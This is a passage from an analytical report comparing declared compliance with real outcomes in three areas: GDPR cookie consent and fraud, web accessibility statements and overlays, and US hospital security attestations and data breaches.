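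They could well be more common in the general population, because people who accept $7.50 to install software that records their browsing are unlikely to be those who care most about privacy. The method also treats a click as good evidence of what benefits the person clicking. But some participants said they had accepted because it was easier, and nobody can foresee a fraud that leaked data will make possible two years later. Farronato and colleagues explicitly leave out the effects of one person's choice on others.

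The comparison between defaults also calls for caution because it depends on what people expect closing a banner to do, and the paper reports those expectations inconsistently. Its description of the model swaps the two groups, so that 52% expect acceptance and 22% expect rejection. This may be only a slip in the text.

The experiment still shows that asking for consent on every site wastes people's time. In everyday browsing, participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each baseline banner and visited an average of 53 different sites a week. If every site had a banner, the lost time would be worth about $4 a week per person at the average American wage of $36 an hour. According to the model, letting people choose once, in the browser, would be worth $3.70 a week more to them than the best banner. Sixty-two percent of participants said they would prefer this.

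The $4 figure is probably too high for Europe. Only about two thirds of popular sites there have a banner, and a site that stores a visitor's choice doesn't need to show the banner again the following week. But the saving could be much smaller and still exceed the gain from improving the banners.

### Did less tracking mean less harm?

Some people regard unwanted tracking as a harm in itself, and for them fewer trackers already means less harm. Most arguments for privacy law also involve harms that can follow from tracking, such as fraud, identity theft or discrimination. A study of American fraud complaints offers the clearest evidence that restricting tracking can reduce harm of this kind.

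In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same person across apps and websites. The change did not affect Android phones, so Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, estimated the share of iPhones in each American zip code before the change. They then compared how financial complaints to a federal consumer agency changed afterwards across zip codes.

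In the August 2025 revision of the study, zip codes with ten percentage points more iPhone users had 6.1% fewer complaints after Apple's change. Complaint trends had not differed beforehand, and the gap opened soon after the change and then widened. Using separate data on reported losses, Bian and colleagues estimated the saving at roughly $274 million a year, about 2% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024.

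Areas with many iPhones differ from areas with few in income and in other ways, and the pandemic was disrupting both fraud and household finances in 2021. Either could explain the decline in complaints, but the types of complaint that fell make this less likely. The decline came mainly from problems that depend on stolen personal data, such as identity theft and account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages and student loans barely changed. Prices for stolen financial data on dark web markets also rose, as one would expect if supply had shrunk.

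Bian and colleagues also studied the United States' 2017 repeal of privacy rules for broadband providers. They found that fraud then rose in areas served by providers with poor data practices. This evidence is less persuasive because the rules had never taken effect, so the repeal can only have changed what providers expected to get away with in future.

Apple's measure was a company's technical default, and no law or checklist required it. The phone withholds the identifier unless the user agrees to share it, so nobody has to trust an app's claim that it respected the user's choice. Bian and colleagues cite a figure showing that 17% of iPhone users had agreed by March 2022. Farronato and colleagues cite an industry estimate of 44% for 2024 and note that Apple's wording discourages sharing. Under the GDPR, by contrast, each website runs its own controls, and most visitors accept. The fraud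 study therefore supports the last step in the chain, from less exposure to less harm, but does not show that European law reduced harm in this way.

None of the GDPR studies described here measured whether fewer people came to harm. Bian and colleagues review a wider set of GDPR studies, which examined web traffic, the supply of apps, venture capital, and how firms collect and disclose data. They describe their own study, which is about Apple rather than the GDPR, as the first to trace the full chain from privacy protection to fraud.

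A European equivalent would be hard to carry out because the GDPR began to apply across the whole EU on one day, leaving no member state without it for comparison. The GDPR also made firms report most data breaches to regulators, so earlier breach counts are a poor baseline. Whether it reduced fraud or identity theft remains unknown.

The side effects are better documented. Johnson and colleagues, in a 2023 study summarised by Miller and colleagues, found 15% fewer trackers after the GDPR but a 17% rise in market concentration, because large companies could better absorb the cost of compliance. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained most. Miller and colleagues are less sure that concentration had to increase. They also cite mixed evidence on whether websites lost traffic, with one study finding 12% fewer page views and another finding no significant effect on how much people used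 European sites.

### The proposal to replace banners with a browser setting

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something close to the one-time choice that did best in the banner experiment, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), websites would have had to obey an automatic signal from the visitor's browser, and makers of large browsers would have had to offer such a signal after four years.

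Such a signal would have been weaker than Apple's default because it only sends the visitor's choice to a website and doesn't stop the site from loading trackers. Sites could still have loaded them after a refusal, as some do now when a visitor clicks "reject". But the signal would have made inspection easier, because a regulator could have sent the same refusal to thousands of sites without finding the right button on each.

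The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the signal from its draft on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026). Germany and France had opposed the idea and warned of damage to the European economy, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position without it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a text that keeps consent as the general rule but lists six purposes that don't need it. They are:

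- transmitting a communication;
- providing a service the user has asked for;
- anonymous counting of a site's own visitors;
- audience measurement for media services;
- security;
- measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being viewed.

Sites would have to let visitors refuse everything else with one click, and they couldn't ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany wanted three. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Member states would have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

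Judging by the American experiment, the one-click rule would help the minority who want to refuse tracking, and the exemptions would remove some banners from sites that only count their visitors. Sites funded by targeted advertising would still have to ask for consent, so people would still spend much of the time they now spend on banners.

The browser signal could still return. In September 2026, 19 organisations asked for it to be reinstated. By late October, the European Parliament had more than 1,000 amendments to consider and had not settled its position, which it must do before negotiations with the Council can begin. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to do so in February 2027.

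## Accessibility claims: what was declared and what disabled people met

Researchers can rarely observe the harm from tracking. The harm from an inaccessible website is easier to observe, because they can see whether a blind person manages to book a concert ticket. Researchers can therefore compare what organisations declare about their websites with what testers find and with what happens when disabled people use the sites.

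### What the guidelines ask for

Most accessibility laws rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of testable criteria from the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body. Level A criteria cover the most basic barriers, AA adds criteria that most developers can still meet, and AAA is so demanding that the consortium advises against requiring it for whole websites. Laws usually require AA, which includes everything in A. According to *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, a 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a website complies only if every element on it meets every relevant criterion.

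Software can test some criteria much better than others:

- Ordinary text must contrast with its background by a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 (criterion 1.4.3, level AA). Software can calculate this from the two colours, though text over a photograph often defeats it.
- An image that conveys information needs a text alternative, which a screen reader can speak aloud to a blind visitor (1.1.1, level A). An ordinary checking program notices when the text is missing but not when it is wrong.
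- Visitors must be able to operate everything with a keyboard, because some cannot use a mouse (2.1.1, level A). Testers usually check this by pressing the Tab key and seeing where they get stuck.

WebAIM (2019), an accessibility group at Utah State University, estimated that software could detect only about 25% of possible accessibility failures. That estimate predates AI models that can describe a page from a screenshot.

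Human testers make mistakes too, so an organisation can claim conformance in good faith and be wrong. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Brajnik and colleagues in which 49 evaluators applied the guidelines. For half of the criteria, the evaluators could not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. Even the experts missed 32% of the real problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms.

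Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible to employees and the public, according to the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026). The EU's Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and apps of public bodies. It relies on EN 301 549, a harmonised standard (a European technical standard for meeting a law's requirements), which includes the WCAG criteria up to level AA. A public body that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the directive's requirements. The European Accessibility Act extended similar duties to many private businesses, including online shops and banks. It took effect on 28 June 2025, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

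### A million home pages

Every February, WebAIM runs its checking program, WAVE, on the home pages of a million popular websites.

| | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home pages with a detected WCAG failure | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Average errors per page | 59.6 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Average elements per page | 782 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The 2025 column comes from WebAIM (2025). In the 2026 column, the number of errors comes from WebAIM (2026), the failure rate from Ott, a web designer, and the page size from Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). The last figure in that column is calculated from these.

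Pages had more errors in 2026 mainly because they had grown, by 14% since 2025. Priority Pixels reports 22.5% growth in a single year, but that is the increase since 2024. Errors per element fell slightly. WebAIM considers that ratio unreliable, because developers can lower it by adding invisible elements, and a disabled visitor still has to get past every error.

The scan covers websites in general and doesn't record which of them claim to conform, so it can't show by itself that any claim is false. The failure rate also counts a page with one low-contrast label the same as a page that no blind person can use. In 2025, a third of the pages had ten errors or fewer. The 5% with no detected errors may still fail the criteria that software can't test.

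The scan offers some indirect evidence that legal duties help. Home pages ending in .gov, which belong to American public bodies, averaged 30.5 errors in 2019 and 19.6 in 2025. That is a fall of 36%, compared with 14% for all pages. But WebAIM changed the ranking it uses to choose its million sites between those years, so some of the .gov pages are different. Pages with advertising also tend to have more errors, and government pages carry little of it. The law may well explain part of the difference, but these figures can't show how much.

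### What British public bodies declared

The EU directive requires public bodies to publish an accessibility statement for each website and app, so their claims can be tested directly. Britain adopted these rules in 2018 and kept the same types of test after leaving the EU. *The Public Sector Bodies (Websites and Mobile Applications) (No. 2) Accessibility Regulations* (2018) require the government to monitor compliance and publish a report every three years.

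Unlike most self-declarations, an accessibility statement must list the site's known faults. A public body can therefore admit that its website fails WCAG and still have a correct statement.

The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 websites and 21 apps tested between January 2022 and September 2024. At first contact, 85% had an accessibility statement, but only 8% of the websites given the shorter type of test had one that met the legal requirements. Many statements left out barriers that the testers found. Some organisations had copied the official template without replacing the sample text. Others had only left out mandatory wording, so the remaining 92% did not all make false claims.

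The shorter test checks a few pages with an automated tool, then with a keyboard and at high zoom. Of 1,151 websites, ten had no issues, and half had more than about 23. The service also audited 52 websites in detail. It found an average of 53 issues per site, and no site was fully compliant.

Testers then sent each organisation a report and gave it 12 weeks to fix the problems. By that deadline, about a third of the websites had fixed them or had a short-term plan to do so. The testers kept writing to the others, and by the end of the process the share was 70%. In 2020–21 the overall share was 59%, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*.

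The Government Digital Service calls the 70% a compliance rate, which is generous because it includes sites that had only promised repairs, and the retest covered only the issues in the first report. The count of individual issues is more informative. Organisations fixed 53% of the 26,171 issues from the shorter tests and left 14% unfixed. Testers did not recheck the remaining third, usually because a page had disappeared or nobody had replied, though many may belong to the roughly 200 cases that were still open.

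Public bodies can also argue that a repair would be a disproportionate burden. By the end of monitoring, they had made this argument for 17% of the websites in the shorter tests and 57% of the apps. Some had not first done the cost assessment that the law requires.

A few organisations needed more than a report from the testers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules in most of the country, wrote to 93 public bodies in England and Wales from 2022. By the time of the report, 66 of them had complied without formal enforcement.

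It is less clear how long the repairs last. The Government Digital Service retested 47 websites that it had first tested in 2020 or 2021. Issues per page fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0. WebAIM's count for the million home pages fell by only about 5% between 2019 and 2024, so the improvement is probably more than a general trend. But the number of sites that satisfied the testers at the end of the process stayed at 23, because six had improved and six had slipped back. The service notes that its methods had changed and that some sites had been rebuilt entirely. It has also seen organisations lose knowledge of the rules when staff leave.

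A better comparison would be with similar sites that the service tested for the first time in the same years. Even without it, the rise from a third to 70% is good evidence that persistent follow-up gets barriers removed.

### What American agencies reported

For its *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, the US General Services Administration asked 60 federal agencies to report how much of their own technology they had tested and how much had fully conformed. The average conformance score was 1.96 out of 5.

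Agencies said that 72% of the public web pages they had tested conformed fully, but only 37% of their ten most viewed pages did. The two figures cover very different sets of pages. The 72% covers roughly 620,000 pages, far too many to test by hand, so most probably passed only an automated scan. The most viewed pages are also likely to be more complicated than pages such as old press releases.

GSA warns that agencies testing a wider range of technology tend to report lower conformance, so an agency can look better by testing less. Hardware had the highest conformance rate (83%), but agencies had tested only 4% of it. For public web pages, 40% of agencies had no way to track test results, and 32% could not estimate how many pages they had.

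The assessment also scores how well each agency has built accessibility into its policies, purchasing and testing. Of the 36 agencies with higher scores, 16 (44%) also had higher conformance. Of the 24 with lower scores, three did. Good procedures seem to help, but part of the relationship comes from the scoring, because testing counts towards the first score and an agency that tests nothing gets a zero for conformance. The other 20 agencies with higher scores had lower conformance, a clear case of policy-practice decoupling.

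Purchasing shows the same gap. Agencies usually write accessibility into their contracts, but fewer than 30% almost always check whether the delivered product conforms.

### What suppliers declared

Instead of testing a product, a buyer can ask for its Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a standard form from an industry association. The form is another self-declaration, in which the supplier states whether the product supports each accessibility criterion. According to Roselli's *How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)* (2026), it can cover WCAG, Section 508, EN 301 549 or all three.

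*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) checked the accessibility forms of 17 suppliers of library databases and similar products against an automated scan. One supplier took nine months to send its form, and another forbade the library to scan its product. The suppliers claimed full compliance with 64% of the items they considered applicable. Of the 189 answers that the scan could check, 37 (19.6%) were wrong, and only one supplier's form had no errors.

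The true rate of false claims is higher than 19.6%. DeLancey counted an error only where a supplier claimed full compliance or said the item didn't apply, but calculated the rate from all 189 answers, including those in which suppliers admitted a problem. The software also examined just three pages of each product and could not check another 83 answers. For text alternatives, nine suppliers claimed full compliance, but the scan found problems in 14 of the 17 products, so at least six of those nine claims must have been false. Some of the faults may have been small, since one bad image was enough to contradict a claim.

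The problem persisted five years later. Zavala and Reidsma (2020), in *Trust, But Verify*, spent three to five minutes on each of seven large library suppliers, running WAVE on a page and then moving through it with the Tab key. Every product had problems that its form did not mention. Taylor & Francis, the only supplier to claim full conformance, had the most. Its site trapped keyboard users among the social media buttons at the bottom of the page. In its 2017 form, Oxford University Press had admitted serious faults that were still there more than two years later.

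The test covered too few suppliers (seven) and pages to establish an error rate, but it shows how quickly a buyer can check a claim. Two librarians finished it in less than 90 minutes in total, including taking notes. Zavala and Reidsma now treat a claim of full conformance as a warning sign and trust a form more when it lists specific problems.

### Compliance from one line of code

Some companies sell a shortcut called an overlay. The website's owner adds a line of code, and the overlay alters each page in the visitor's browser without changing the site itself. Visitors typically get a menu that lets them adjust contrast and text size or stop animations.

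One such company, accessiBe, sold an overlay called accessWidget from $490 a year. It said that the overlay's menu immediately met 30% of WCAG's requirements and that artificial intelligence would meet the other 70% within 48 hours, including those for keyboard navigation and image descriptions. It also said that the AI would rescan the site every day.

The FTC's complaint describes what testers found on websites that used the product. The overlay described a picture of a meat dish as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button, and in a mortgage calculator it read "text" instead of the 20% down payment. Some search boxes trapped keyboard users. A scan for missing descriptions would have passed the picture of the meat, even though its description would have misinformed a blind customer. According to the complaint, accessiBe's own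 testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they examined by hand.

The company settled, so no court tested the allegations. According to the FTC, the final order of April 2025 requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant. The complaint refers to barriers "in a number of instances" but gives no failure rate, so it undermines the promise of full compliance without showing whether the overlay left websites better or worse on average.

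Reports from users support the same conclusion but don't answer that question either. The National Federation of the Blind wrote to the FTC in support of the complaint and the order, and the FTC published its reply. The law firm Fredrikson notes that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. Companies that already feared a lawsuit may have been the most likely to buy accessiBe, so the lawsuits alone are weak evidence about the product. In a fair test, disabled people would do the same tasks on the same websites with the overlay on and off.

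### How much conformance helps blind users

An accurate claim helps people only if meeting the criteria removes the barriers they face. Power and colleagues asked 32 blind people to carry out everyday tasks, such as finding information about council tax, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site. The participants encountered 1,383 problems, and the researchers checked whether WCAG 2.0, the current version at the time, had a criterion covering each one and whether the page met it.

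| Relation to WCAG 2.0 | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| No criterion clearly covered the problem | 49.6% |
| A criterion covered it, but the page did not meet the criterion | 42.0% |
| The page met the criterion and the problem occurred anyway | 8.4% |

Full conformance could therefore have removed at most 42% of the problems. The other 58% would have remained, which is means-ends decoupling. The paper's abstract describes the last group as 16.7% of websites, but in its results the figure is a share of the problems WCAG covered.

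Some criteria accept solutions that people don't find useful. A video could pass at level A with a written description of what happens on screen, but blind participants wanted a spoken one. On other pages, developers had followed the advice on describing links, but participants still couldn't tell where the links led.

Power and colleagues also reported that websites conforming to WCAG 2.0 did not have significantly fewer problems than the others, but the test statistic behind this finding looks like a mistake. They counted three near misses as conforming, so the seven conforming sites averaged 59 problems, compared with 108 on the other nine. Repeating their type of test on the totals in their table gives a statistic of 5.6, which is significant (p ≈ 0.03), while the paper reports 2.4. The same calculation exactly reproduces their published result for the older WCAG 1.0.

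The gap between 59 and 108 doesn't prove that conformance caused the difference. The conforming sites included a small law practice's, while the others included Ford's and Ticketmaster's, which have far more that can go wrong. But the paper also found that sites violating more criteria gave users more problems (a correlation of 0.54, leaving out Ticketmaster as an outlier). Together, these results make a reasonable case for WCAG as a partial remedy.

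Accessibility specialists also objected that many of the problems the guidelines did not cover, such as slow pages, broken links and information in an unexpected place, would annoy anyone. Andrew Kirkpatrick, writing in WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives* (2012), agreed that these were problems for users but doubted that an accessibility standard should cover them. Another contributor to the list thought the study focused too much on blind people, who are only one of the groups the guidelines serve.

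Kirkpatrick's point is valid, but it explains only part of the gap. Six categories, containing 256 problems, had no relevant WCAG criterion. Even with those excluded, WCAG would have missed 38% of the remaining problems. Power and colleagues reply that blind people rate the problems they share with sighted users as more severe than sighted users do, and that WCAG already covers some general usability issues, such as helping users identify their errors.

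Other studies also found large gaps, though of different sizes. For a 2004 report, Britain's Disability Rights Commission had disabled people carry out 913 tasks on 100 websites, and WCAG 1.0 did not cover 45% of the problems they reported. Rømen and Svanæs, whom DeLancey quotes, found in 2012 that WCAG 2.0 alone would have missed more than two thirds of the problems in their research. An earlier study by the same pair had only seven participants and two websites, so results of this kind can depend heavily on who takes part and what they try to do. All these figures predate versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the guidelines, which added criteria.

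A 2011 study by Dermody and Majekodunmi, which DeLancey summarises, asked ten students with print disabilities to find and read an article in three library databases. This came closer than counting problems does to showing how often people fail at what they set out to do. Accessibility barriers caused almost a third of the failures. Other causes included search terms that found nothing. Organisations could run small tests like this on their own websites, but most American federal agencies told GSA that they don't test with disabled people before releasing a product.

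## US hospitals: security attestations and patient data breaches

Outsiders can't test a hospital's security the way they can test a public website, so researchers have to judge it by the breaches that come to light. From 2011, the federal government paid American hospitals to attest, among other things, that they had analysed their security risks. Some attested early and others late or not at all, so researchers could compare their breach records.

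### Payments for an existing duty

Congress created the programme in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 to get hospitals and doctors to replace paper files with electronic health records. Hospitals received payments if they adopted certified software and attested to making "meaningful use" of it. In the first stage, hospitals had to satisfy 14 core measures, five of which dealt with medication, according to *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs*.

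Only one measure covered security. It required hospitals to "conduct or review a security risk analysis" and make security updates as necessary (IAPP, 2010). A risk analysis assesses what could go wrong with patients' data and how likely that is. HIPAA's Security Rule already required one, so the government was paying hospitals to confirm that they obeyed an existing rule.

The Congressional Budget Office expected net payments of about $30 billion over the life of the programme. Hospitals that missed the requirements faced cuts in their Medicare payments from October 2014, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The programme succeeded in spreading electronic records. The yearly increase in adoption grew by 7.9 percentage points more at eligible hospitals than at ineligible ones, according to a study summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs: MU Program Led to Spike in Hospitals'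 EHR Adoption Rates*.

### Did they do the risk analysis?

Many organisations probably did their risk analysis badly or not at all. In 2016 and 2017, HHS audited the documents of 166 health-care organisations and 41 of their contractors, and checked the risk analyses of 63 of the organisations and all the contractors, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the contractors had "substantially fulfilled" the risk analysis requirement, according to another law firm, Bricker Graydon, in *HHS OCR announces results of most recent round of HIPAA audits*. The figures for the next step, managing the risks they had found, were 6% and 12%.

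These audits don't show how many attestations were false, because they included organisations other than hospitals and some that had not claimed the payments. An auditor who reads only documents can also fail a hospital that did the work but kept poor records, or pass one that wrote a good analysis but didn't act on it. Still, a pass rate of about one in seven is very low after five years of payments for this one item.

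A false attestation carried little risk. Coffey Health System, which runs a 25-bed hospital in Kansas, paid $250,000 to settle a case that alleged it had falsely attested to risk analyses for 2012 and 2013 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, *Kansas Hospital Agrees to Pay $250,000 To Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, 2019). Two whistleblowers brought the case, and the settlement did not establish liability. Coffey had received $2.2 million in incentive payments (Fierce Healthcare, *Coffey Health's $250K settlement highlights meaningful use documentation risks*, 2019), so the settlement equaled about 11% of what it had received.

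A breach does not prove that an attestation was false. In *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation*, McNeil (2016) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's case against Kettering Health System in Ohio on this point. The ruling seems right, since a hospital can analyse its risks properly and still lose data.

### Breaches after attestation

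Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson published the main study of attestation and breaches in 2018. An earlier version, presented at a workshop in 2014, covered 4,672 hospitals, of which 1,472 had attested. These hospitals reported 606 breaches between 2008 and 2014, according to notes on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2014).

Kwon and Johnson used each hospital's characteristics to estimate its probability of attesting, called a propensity score. They matched hospitals that attested with hospitals that had similar scores but did not attest, to avoid comparing a large city hospital with a rural clinic. They then applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, and difference-in-differences also removes hidden differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing culture of care. Neither method removes a hidden difference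 that changes around the time of attestation, such as the hiring of a new security chief.

The results depended on the kind of breach.

| Kind of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

Attestation may not have caused the fall in breaches by outsiders. According to the workshop version, hospitals attested sooner if outsiders had already breached them, and breaches tend to fall after a bad year anyway. That alone would produce the pattern Kwon and Johnson found, an early drop with no further gain. Matching guards against this only if the hospitals compared had similar breach histories.

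The lack of a link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders may also mean little, because a study with so few cases could easily miss a real effect. There were 606 breaches among 4,672 hospitals over about six and a half years, so roughly 2% of hospitals had one in a given year. At that rate, the 1,472 attesting hospitals would have had about 30 breaches a year. In a similar data set described below, 28% of breaches were malicious, which would mean eight or nine malicious breaches a year by outsiders and insiders combined.

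### Was the early rise in accidents real?

New record systems may have caused the early rise in accidental breaches by leading staff to make more mistakes, or the risk analysis and new software may have helped hospitals notice mistakes they had always made.

*How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* (Kim and Kwon, 2019) supports the first explanation. Kim and Kwon studied hospitals from 2005 to 2012 and separated the effects of adopting electronic records from those of pursuing meaningful use. Adopting electronic records multiplied the risk of a breach by 3.1, mostly through accidents. Pursuing meaningful use had no significant effect on breaches overall but multiplied the risk of an accidental breach by 1.8. Only 30% of the hospitals pursuing meaningful use had attested by 2012, so the extra accidents seem to come from the work of changing systems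 rather than from attesting.

Hospitals that adopt electronic records differ from those that don't, so Kim and Kwon used instrumental variables, which are factors that make adoption more likely but should have no other connection with breaches. One example is how many hospitals in the same state had already adopted. But states with many early adopters may also have been better at getting breaches reported, which would weaken this approach. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Kim and Kwon repeated the analysis with fewer of these factors, the estimate for electronic records ranged from 2.4 to 3.4, and the lowest was not statistically significant.

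According to notes on the workshop version, accidental breaches at attesting hospitals rose before attestation was introduced and fell afterwards, whereas in the published version the rise came after attestation. The notes were taken live and may be wrong, but a rise that began during preparation would again suggest that the new systems caused it.

Better detection could still explain part of the rise, because electronic systems, unlike paper folders, can log who opened which file. But if detection explained all of it, hospitals should also have discovered more malicious snooping by staff. Kwon and Johnson found no such increase, although this finding rests on the small numbers already mentioned.

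If the early rise came from disruption, the later fall may only be a return to normal once staff had learned the system. If the rise came from better detection, hospitals were presumably still detecting more when recorded accidents fell, so the true number must have fallen by more than the recorded number. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by looking at breaches that patients, police or journalists discovered, because those depend much less on the hospital's own monitoring.

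### Compliance helped the weaker hospitals

The average effect of compliance can hide differences between hospitals that started with little security and those that already had plenty. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) looked for such differences in data from 243 hospitals. Because compliance may prevent breaches and a breach can also change a hospital's compliance, they estimated both effects together.

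In hospitals with immature security operations, compliance significantly improved actual security. In mature ones, compliance had no effect on security, but breaches lowered compliance. The difference makes sense if a checklist mostly contains things a well-run hospital already does.

However, the measure of compliance is weak because it was *perceived* compliance. *Security practices and regulatory compliance in the healthcare industry*, a related paper by the same pair, used a telephone survey in which 250 organisations reported their own compliance and breaches. A manager who has just dealt with a breach may rate the hospital's compliance lower even if nothing else has changed. An experienced security team may also find more breaches and judge itself more harshly, which would hide a benefit in mature hospitals.

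Johnson (2013) draws a similar lesson in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*, from another study of 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. But hospitals that plan ahead probably do other things well too, so the timing of the investment may not explain the whole difference.

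### Symbolic and substantive adopters

The 2013 study suggests that the same rule has different effects in different hospitals. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues tried to identify which of thousands of hospitals had security technology mostly for show. They call a hospital a symbolic adopter if it acquires technology to look respectable without building it into daily work (policy-practice decoupling), and a substantive adopter if it does build it in.

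Nobody had data on how staff used the technology, so Angst and colleagues inferred the two groups from breaches. For each hospital they recorded whether it had a breach in each year from 2005 to 2013. They also counted how many security technologies it had, from a list that included firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. Their statistical model, a growth mixture model, assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own starting risk and trend:

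log-odds of a breach = (*a* + *b* × technologies) + (*c* + *d* × technologies) × years since 2005

The software finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for each group that best fit the breach records, and estimates each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. A separate step then tests which characteristics are associated with group membership.

Breach risk stayed low and fairly flat in the group of hospitals that Angst and colleagues called substantive, but climbed steeply in the group they called symbolic. By 2013, the modelled chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so at a rate of 38% or more, the symbolic group can't have contained more than about one hospital in twenty.

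Concluding from this that symbolic adoption leads to breaches would be circular, because the researchers used rising breach rates to classify hospitals as symbolic adopters. The independent evidence is that theory had predicted which hospitals would be in this group. According to the paper, they were more often old, small, for-profit or faith-based, and they more often belonged to smaller health systems and had less advanced technology. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but found that they were less likely to be.

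Even this evidence is doubtful, because the paper may have mixed up the two groups. In the software output in its appendix, class 1 is the group with rising breaches. The output gives two sets of coefficients for the hospitals' characteristics that differ only in sign. The main text uses the set with class 1 as the reference group, but those coefficients should describe membership of the other group. If so, the hospitals with rising breaches were mostly large, non-profit teaching hospitals with advanced technology.

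The simple correlations in the appendix mostly fit the reversed reading. Breaches were more common in larger hospitals (0.28), in those with more advanced technology (0.25) and in teaching hospitals (0.22). The exception is for-profit status, which had a weak positive correlation with breaches (0.10). These correlations don't prove an error, because the numbering of groups can change between runs of such a model. Until someone reruns the analysis, a regulator shouldn't use the paper's list of characteristics to decide which hospitals to inspect.

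The findings on technology don't depend on these labels. Across all hospitals, each additional security technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, similar to what Miller and Tucker had found for encryption. Technology didn't significantly reduce breaches in either group. The risk associated with each extra technology grew faster in the symbolic group (*d* = 0.06, against 0.02), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

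In a more recent study, by contrast, hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patients' records, had a 35% lower risk of a breach, according to a research summary from Temple University (2025). They also adopted more security technologies after joining, and the benefit was larger where the exchange was well governed or the state had security laws. Members of an exchange depend on each other's security, which may give them a stronger reason to maintain it than a yearly attestation does. But joining an exchange is different from completing a checklist, so the study doesn't show that attestation reduces breaches.

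### What breach counts leave out

The older studies took most of their breaches from the same few public lists, and they still disagree about how many there were.

| Year | Breaches in Angst and colleagues | Breaches in Kim and Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 | 11 |
| 2006 | 202 | 25 |
| 2007 | 37 | 46 |
| 2008 | 150 | 24 |
| 2009 | 65 | 38 |
| 2010 | 52 | 96 |
| 2011 | 135 | 85 |
| 2012 | 167 | 72 |

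The two columns are almost uncorrelated (0.06), probably mainly because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a health system as a breach at every hospital in it. They point out that most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their system, so a breach at one may put the data of all of them at risk. But this method counts one mistake at a chain of 100 hospitals as 100 breaches, and a statistical test that treats those as separate events will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

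The jump in Kim and Kwon's count from 2009 to 2010 is probably due in large part to reporting. The public HHS list of breaches that affected 500 or more people starts with reports submitted in October 2009. The list omits smaller breaches and any that a hospital never discovers. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered.

Moving to electronic records probably caused more accidental breaches for a time. The programme paid hospitals to make that move while requiring one security item, a risk analysis, which most organisations did poorly. Compliance may have helped the weakest hospitals, but there is little evidence that attestation itself prevented breaches by outsiders. None of these studies can separate the effect of the risk analysis from that of the rest of the programme.

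None of the studies measured harm to patients either. Most recorded only whether a hospital had a breach, so a lost memory stick could count the same as an attack that closed the wards. Clement's (2023) paper on breaches and hospital mergers describes an Alabama hospital whose computers were down for three weeks in 2019 because of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. A baby born there during the attack died nine months later, and the mother alleges in a lawsuit that missing medical data led to the death.

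Clement also cites a 2019 study by Choi and Johnson that found higher death rates and poorer care at hospitals after breaches. The cause could be the attack or the security measures that hospitals add afterwards, which could slow doctors down. If the security measures are the cause, a checklist could reduce breaches and still hurt patients. Researchers could test this by comparing death rates, as well as breaches, at hospitals that attested and similar hospitals that did not.

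## Security certificates that businesses demand of each other: PCI DSS, ISO 27001 and SOC 2

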